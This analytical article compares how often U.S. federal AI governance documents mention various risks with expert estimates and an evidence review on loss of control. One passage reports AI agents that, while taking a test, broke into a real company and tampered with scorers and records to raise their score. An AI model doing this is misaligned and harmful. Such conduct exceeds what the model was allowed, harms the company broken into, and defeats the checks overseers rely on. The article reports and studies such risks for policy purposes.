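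Before sorting the whole collection, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as CSET reported when it announced the pilot. Six documents are too few to test the rarer categories. The model later found the category closest to rogue AI in only one in 18 federal documents. At that rate, there is a 71% chance that none of six randomly chosen federal documents would mention it.

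The MIT group also warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use governance language, and that its scores are broad indications rather than precise measurements. Readers can look up the model's scores for a particular document in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*.

In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, security flaws in AI systems, and lack of transparency. In the full collection, according to charts in the team's April 2026 update, the most covered are security flaws, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks (which arise when AI systems interact), the devaluation of human work, the centralization of power, and environmental harm.

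The group suggests that officials may write most about risks that fit existing regulatory concepts or that they already have legal and technical tools to handle. That would explain why security and privacy are prominent, even if the way people talk about AI had no effect.

### What 684 federal documents mention

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for 684 of the documents. These are American federal documents, proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The table shows the categories most relevant here. The last column shows what proportion of the documents mentioning a risk also set out clear measures against it.

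| Risk | Documents | Share of all 684 | With clear measures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 27% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 39% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 38% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 33% |
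| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 38% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 29% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 11% |

The counts for fraud and cyberattacks may be swapped, because the paper's appendix prints each one's definition beside the other's name. Either way, each of the three misuse categories (fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks) appears in at least about three times as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals.

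The category for AI pursuing its own goals ties for 17th of the 24, and only ten documents set out clear measures against it, which suggests that rogue AI had not preoccupied federal officials. Multi-agent risks come up even less often. They include collusion between AI systems, so the attack on Hugging Face, six months after the study's cutoff, is an obvious example. Federal documents had barely discussed such risks before the attack.

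More documents name less dramatic failures than name AI pursuing its own goals. Lack of capability or robustness appears in almost seven times as many. Overreliance, the nearest category to sycophancy, and unequal performance, the failure in the healthcare software, each appear in about twice as many. These numbers aren't high, but fear of rogue AI is very unlikely to have lowered them, since so few documents mention it.

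The category for AI pursuing its own goals is also broader than its name suggests, because it covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, including through reward hacking. Some of the 38 documents may therefore be about badly chosen targets rather than scheming, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. Some talk of rogue AI is probably counted under "dangerous capabilities" instead, since that category includes deception and self-proliferation, but also weapons development by malicious people.

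None of the 18 state committee reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. At the federal rate, the expected number would be one, and the chance of finding none would be about 36%. The state reports are therefore not very different from what federal officials were writing.

Competition between AI developers or between states comes up in 251 federal documents, more than six times as many as mention AI pursuing its own goals. Hung and colleagues also counted how many documents discuss each sector. National security appears in 415, and 68% of those describe in some detail how to govern AI there. Health care appears in 170, of which 39% go into detail, and finance appears in 93. Coverage of finance and health care falls furthest short of how vulnerable experts rate those sectors.

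The shortfall in health care may matter more to the critics than anything in the table, because many ordinary failures would happen in hospitals. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, since AGORA leaves out many general rules that hospitals and banks already follow. Concern about foreign rivals could explain any real shortfall as easily as concern about rogue AI.

### What experts consider serious

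These counts can't show whether 38 documents are too few or too many without a benchmark. The most detailed one available is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which 272 experts chose their three main concerns. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

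The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, but only for risks within their expertise. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. They made one estimate assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

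They put the chance of a catastrophe without new measures at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. For AI pursuing its own goals, the estimate was about 17%, and it fell to 9% with pragmatic measures, one of the larger reductions in the study. A legislator might take this as a sign that regulation could do a lot of good, though according to the paper, higher estimates also have more room to fall.

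The rank of overreliance and unsafe use depends on which question the experts were asked. It came eighth among their main concerns but 20th by severity, and it ranks 14th in the federal documents. Officials therefore pay it too little attention by the first list and too much by the second. One possible reason for its lower severity rank is that the scale makes a cyberattack easier to imagine than a gradual change. It is hard to estimate the deaths or dollar losses from a chatbot that makes millions of people's decisions slightly worse.

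The probabilities are likely too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the paper notes that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled forecasters do. People who agree to answer a long survey about AI risks may also be more worried than their colleagues.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even under the more hopeful assumption. Without new measures, 18 of them reached at least 10%, a level that most established approaches to risk would treat as intolerable, according to the paper. Taken literally, these estimates imply that nearly everything needs much more regulation, so they give officials little help in deciding what to leave out.

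### How strong the evidence for loss of control is

Officials could instead focus mostly on the risks with the best evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, examined 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

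They rated six of the properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. They called autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself, "speculative" because the only two studies of it had conflicting findings. They rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". No study received the top score for whether its findings hold outside the laboratory.

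These ratings depend heavily on judgment. All three raters gave the same score only 60% of the time, although they rarely disagreed by more than one step. The review estimates that a stricter rater would call most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one would raise strategic deception to "highly plausible".

The review doesn't cover the Hugging Face incident, because its search for studies ended in August 2025 and its evidence concerns models available by the middle of that year. The incident bears directly on reward hacking, where the main uncertainty in the review was whether models would do it outside artificial experiments. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but they broke into a real company to try to get a better score. The low rating for situational awareness also looks out of date, since the agents knew which test they were taking and had read the paper about it.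 The evidence on strategic deception is more ambiguous, because the agents tampered with scorers and records but rarely tried to mislead people.

The review also leaves out passive loss of control, in which people hand decisions over to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them. Critics might most want regulators to notice this slow, undramatic kind.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk, so it can't be converted to a percentage and compared with a count of documents. The review warns that loss of control may look less well supported than risks with simpler causes even when it is just as dangerous, so a benchmark based on evidence alone would be biased against it. The review also notes that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication help with misuse, so the money spent on them is not all diverted from other risks.

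### One ratio with different benchmarks

The 684 federal documents contain 2,628 mentions of the 24 risks, counting each risk once per document. AI pursuing its own goals accounts for 38 of those mentions, or 1.4%.

The experts' estimates can serve as the benchmark. With pragmatic measures in place, they gave AI pursuing its own goals a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe. The study gives seven of the 24 probabilities in its text, which add up to 74 percentage points, and puts the other 17 between 5% and 10%. The total is therefore between 159 and 244 points, and AI pursuing its own goals makes up 3.7% to 5.7% of it. Dividing 1.4% by those shares gives a ratio of about 0.26 to 0.39, so the risk is clearly underweight.

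A benchmark based on incident records, which tend to favor harms that people have already noticed, could easily lead to the opposite answer. If, to use an invented figure, one recorded incident in 200 involved an AI system pursuing its own goals, the risk's share of the benchmark would be 0.5% and the ratio would be 2.9.

| Benchmark | Share of benchmark | Ratio | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Experts' estimates of catastrophe | 3.7–5.7% | 0.26–0.39 | Underweight |
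| Equal attention to all 24 risks | 4.2% | 0.35 | Underweight |
| Incident records (invented figure) | 0.5% | 2.9 | Overweight |

The answer changes if the risk makes up less than 1.4% of the benchmark, or about one incident in 70. People who consider loss of control speculative will prefer to count incidents, while those who fear an unprecedented disaster will trust the experts.

Other choices about what to count matter less. If only documents with clear measures count, the ratio against the experts' estimates falls slightly, to between 0.22 and 0.34. If dangerous capabilities also count as rogue AI, the ratio rises to between about 0.46 and 0.71, which is still below one.

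Each expert chose three main concerns, and 23.5% of them chose power centralization, which gave it 7.8% of all choices. It received only 0.8% of the mentions in federal documents, so the ratio of its share of mentions to its share of choices is about 0.1. The experts' other four leading concerns (weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities) also have ratios below one. Security flaws, governance failure, lack of robustness and competition together account for 42% of all mentions. If anything crowded other risks out of these documents, it was probably those four subjects, one of which is a dull failure of the kind critics want officials to take seriously.

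### What a mention is worth

Counts of mentions don't measure the budgets, legal duties or inspectors assigned to a risk. One agency might publish ten documents that each warn about overreliance in a sentence, while another publishes a single document and hires 50 people to test for it. By this count, the first would appear ten times as attentive. Many of the documents are also bills that never became law.

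Hung and colleagues gave every document the same weight. A section of a flood forecasting law that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research priority counts as much as a major executive order.

AGORA's focus on AI also makes some failures look more neglected than they are. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a cloned voice, and the state attorneys general relied partly on older laws when they challenged flattering chatbots. No comparable body of older law covers machines that pursue their own goals. The counts therefore probably understate regulators' powers over misuse and sycophancy more than their powers over rogue AI.

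The results also say little about other countries. Even the full AGORA collection consists mostly of American government proposals, the majority of them federal.

For this dispute, the most important limit of the federal counts is that they stop in January 2026, before the kill switch bill and everything else that followed the summer's headlines about rogue models. Researchers could run the same model on documents published since July. At the earlier rate, about six in every 100 would mention AI pursuing its own goals, and a sample of 100 would contain 12 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. A rise that large would show that officials had become more interested in the subject, though the break-in could have caused it even if nobody had used the word "rogue". To show neglect as well, the critics would need to find fewer documents about robustness, overreliance and misuse than before.
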